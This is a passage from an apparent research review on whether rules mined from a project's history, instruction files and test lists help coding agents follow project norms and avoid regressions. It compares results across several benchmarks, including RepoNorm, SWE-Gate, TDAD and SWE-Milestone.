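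Yu and colleagues gave agents the design constraints for an issue after they had written a patch, then required them to revise it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of patches that broke a constraint fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, the largest reduction for any model. The share remained above 30% for every model. The test pass rate fell for every model except GPT-5.

The benefit might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers selected the constraints with the help of the accepted patch or its review. They also had no comparison group that revised its patches without seeing the constraints, so some of the improvement, and some of the damage to working code, may come from making a second attempt.

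For SWE-CC, the researchers put all of a project's policies into one local file and told the agents to read it. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, while the share of issues solved fell by less than one point. The gain varied widely by kind of policy. Compliance with commit conventions rose from about 62% to 89%, but compliance with rules on language style rose only from 84% to about 86%, because models already write conventional Python without the file. Compliance with rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose from 18% to 29%, still the lowest of any category.

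The next table shows what share of the breaches disappeared in each of these trials:

| Trial | What agents received | Breaches before | Breaches after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gate, all four models | The one requirement under test | 49% of patches that repaired the bug | 34% | 30% |
| SWE-CC, average | All of the project's policies | 43% of applicable policies | 34% | 20% |
| SWE-Shield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Constraints selected for the issue | 37% of patches | 31% | 17% |

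The trials used different measures, so the ranking means little. But in each trial the agents had the relevant rules, and at least two thirds of the breaches remained. Agents would therefore still commit many breaches even if a miner had perfect precision and coverage, if its rules served only as advice. Automatic feedback, such as ContextCov's, may work better.

### Norms prepared before the task

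Developers who mine a project's history have to prepare the rules without knowing what the next task will be. Kaifeng He and colleagues tested rules prepared this way with RepoNorm, using 121 programming tasks in six small Python projects. Three inexpensive models attempted every task under three conditions: with no extra guidance, with general documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki, and with the norms RepoNorm had accepted. The agents chose which norms to read.

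The researchers divided the norms into two groups. Contribution norms cover the tests, documentation, changelog entries, style and type information that should accompany a change. Behavioural norms cover what the program does when it runs, its public interfaces, its compatibility with older code and the other software it depends on. The results without guidance and with RepoNorm were:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
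|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms followed | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioural norms followed | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks that also passed every norm check | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

RepoNorm removed between 11% and 23% of the breaches of contribution norms, similar to the reductions in the other trials. For all three models, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement excludes zero, compared with either no guidance or CodeWiki's documentation. CodeWiki itself had little effect on these norms, so the benefit didn't come merely from extra information about the project.

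The evidence on functional success is weaker. Across the three models, agents passed the functional tests in 190 of 363 runs with RepoNorm, 180 with CodeWiki's documentation, and 163 without guidance. All three models improved with RepoNorm, so a real effect is plausible, but none of the individual improvements was statistically significant. Because CodeWiki's result was close to RepoNorm's, any real gain may come mostly from general information about the project, which an agent could get without mined norms.

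Very few patches met every requirement. DeepSeek did best, succeeding completely on 10 of 121 tasks. On average, more than eight norms applied to each task, and missing one was enough to fail.

The agents used 34% more tokens and took 25% longer with RepoNorm than without guidance. Preparing the norms took about nine minutes for each version of a project, and agents can reuse them for many tasks. The main overhead is therefore the extra reading and work on every task.

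### What this means for protecting behaviour

Mining invariants was originally meant to protect behaviour, but RepoNorm's clear gains were for non-behavioural norms, such as adding changelog entries. A missing entry takes up some of a maintainer's time but doesn't break anyone's program. For behavioural norms, the changes were small and went in both directions, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

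One reason is that the agents already followed 88% to 96% of the behavioural norms without guidance, which left little room for improvement. They probably did so because an agent has to respect many of these norms just to make its change work. For DeepSeek, perfect compliance would have added only 3.5 percentage points.

Still, a high average doesn't mean behaviour is safe. Suppose four behavioural norms apply to each change, and an agent follows each one 96% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about 15% of its changes will break at least one norm. If it follows each norm 88% of the time, about 40% will.

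Another reason may be low coverage. RepoNorm's accepted norms fully covered only about a fifth of the norms that mattered for the tasks, so agents often had no norm to follow. The researchers did not give the coding agents the larger set of norms, which has better coverage.

SWE-Gate gives a more hopeful result for rules about behaviour. Many of its requirements concern what a program does, such as which error it raises or the order of its results, and agents broke about half of the requirements when nobody mentioned them. The two studies are compatible because they chose their rules differently. RepoNorm's benchmark includes every norm found for a task, and an agent would follow most of the behavioural ones without being told. SWE-Gate includes only requirements that a natural repair could break.

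A rule miner could help prevent regressions if it found the rules that agents are likely to break. Adding rules that agents already follow would raise the cost of every task and prevent few regressions. DynaMine, Kleene and *Learning to Commit* try to use past fixes or a model's own failures to select the rules likely to be broken, but nobody has yet shown that this reduces regressions.

### Instruction files and the search for the right place

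General instruction files such as AGENTS.md provide a useful comparison, although most of their content doesn't come from a project's history. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 tasks from lesser-known Python projects. Developers had written or edited a file for each of the lesser-known projects, so the researchers could compare it with a file generated by the agent and with no file.

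Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the other tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these effects was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so it is weak evidence. Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

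The agents did follow the files. They used a Python tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. But the code overviews in many of these files did not help them reach the files relevant to the task sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured success only by tests, so their trial can't show whether the files improved compliance with a project's norms. RepoNorm's results suggest that a benefit would appear in compliance. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere in the project, which is also a sensible standard for a mined rule.

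*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists this trial and Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) among the null or conflicting results on instruction files. Khatri used two agents and compared ways of supplying the guidance, such as giving an agent the whole file at the start or only a hint about where to look things up.

A positive result comes from Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, who improved the guidance by testing it. They started with a short generated description of each project and some general advice, then repeated these steps three to five times:

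1. A language model invents ten bug-fixing tasks for the project.
2. Using the current guidance, the model attempts each task in a single response.
3. The model judges the attempts and proposes changes to the guidance.
4. A program applies up to five changes and keeps the text under 3,000 characters.

The researchers then ran an agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times under each condition. It solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with the starting text and 33.0% with the refined text. The refined text's improvements over both other conditions were statistically significant.

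With the refined text, the agent produced a patch that the benchmark could test in 56% of tasks, compared with 42% without guidance. About 60% of the testable patches were correct in either case, so the guidance did not make the patches themselves better. The refined text seems to have helped mainly by leading the agent to the right part of the code. Many of the tasks that the agent solved reliably only with the refined text were easy fixes in unexpected places. For instance, an issue might name a function that users call when the fault is in an internal file.

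This benefit may shrink with better models. The agent used a small model with a context window of only about 16,000 tokens, and a stronger one would probably find more of these places unaided. Guidance refined for one model also disrupted the work of another, so a project that tunes its mined rules to one model may have to retest them when it changes models.

Shepard and Albrecht did not use the project's history, and most of the lines they added were about how to debug or where to look. But a similar loop could test mined rules by checking whether an agent breaks a rule before reading it and follows it afterward.

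### Telling agents which tests a change endangers

A project can also protect existing behaviour by having agents run the relevant tests. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that analyses a project's code and lists the tests connected to each source file. After a change, the agent looks up the files it edited, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. They counted how many tests that had previously passed failed after the agent's patch:

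| | No extra instructions | Instructions to write tests first | Those instructions and the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 of 86 (30%) | 25 of 75 (33%) | 25 of 74 (33%) |
| Issues solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

The number of broken tests fell by 407, or 72%, but the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407. In one, the patch without the list broke all 322 tests, while the patch with the list broke 12. In the other, the patch without the list broke all 80 tests, and the agent with the list produced no patch. A patch that breaks every test probably has a basic fault, such as code that won't load, which running almost any test would reveal.

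Instructions to write tests first, without the list, appeared to make results worse. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space that the small model needed for code, and that the agent attempted larger changes. This result also depends on a few tasks, since three patches that broke every test produced 603 of the 799 failures. The researchers did no significance tests. In a second trial of 25 tasks with another model, the list raised the number of solved issues from 6 to 8, and no patch broke any tests with or without it.

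The list can protect only behaviour that a test already covers, so it would not have prevented the agent's mistake in tiktoken. Mined rules are meant to fill such gaps. If a project turned a mined rule into a test, the list could direct agents to that test whenever they changed the relevant code.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these trials tested whether agents followed a project's norms better with mined rules than with good handwritten ones. That comparison matters because many projects already have written rules. Zarzycki found at least one rule in 98% of the repositories that had instruction files. The most common subjects were code conventions (74% of repositories), building the software (73%) and how agents should work (67%). Mined rules would partly duplicate these. A useful trial would give some agents the maintainers' file, others the mined rules and others both,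 then measure compliance with the project's norms as well as test results.

The trials also used rules only as advice, so they can't show how many regressions would be stopped by blocking changes that break a mined rule, or how often an agent would damage correct code to satisfy a wrong one. ContextCov's checks are the closest substitute, but they came from written instructions rather than project history.

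Most of the models were small or are no longer among the best. Stronger models could benefit either more or less from mined rules. In SWE-Gate, the strongest model gained most from knowing the requirement, which suggests that better models make better use of rules. But they may also find more of a project's written rules without a miner.

The small size of the test projects also limits the evidence, especially for RepoNorm, whose largest test project had about 58,000 lines of text, including documentation. In a project a hundred times larger, a miner would probably report far more norms, and an agent would have more trouble finding the few that apply. Kaifeng He and colleagues acknowledge that agents may overlook relevant norms among many entries.

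Finally, each trial reset the project after every task, so an agent never had to build on its earlier mistakes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long series of related tasks in seven open-source projects, each task building on the agent's own earlier work. It scored agents on how completely they added features and how well they avoided regressions. Frontier models that score over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% here. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than they could fix them and eventually held up later work. Mined rules might help more in this setting, because preventing one early regression could save several later tasks.
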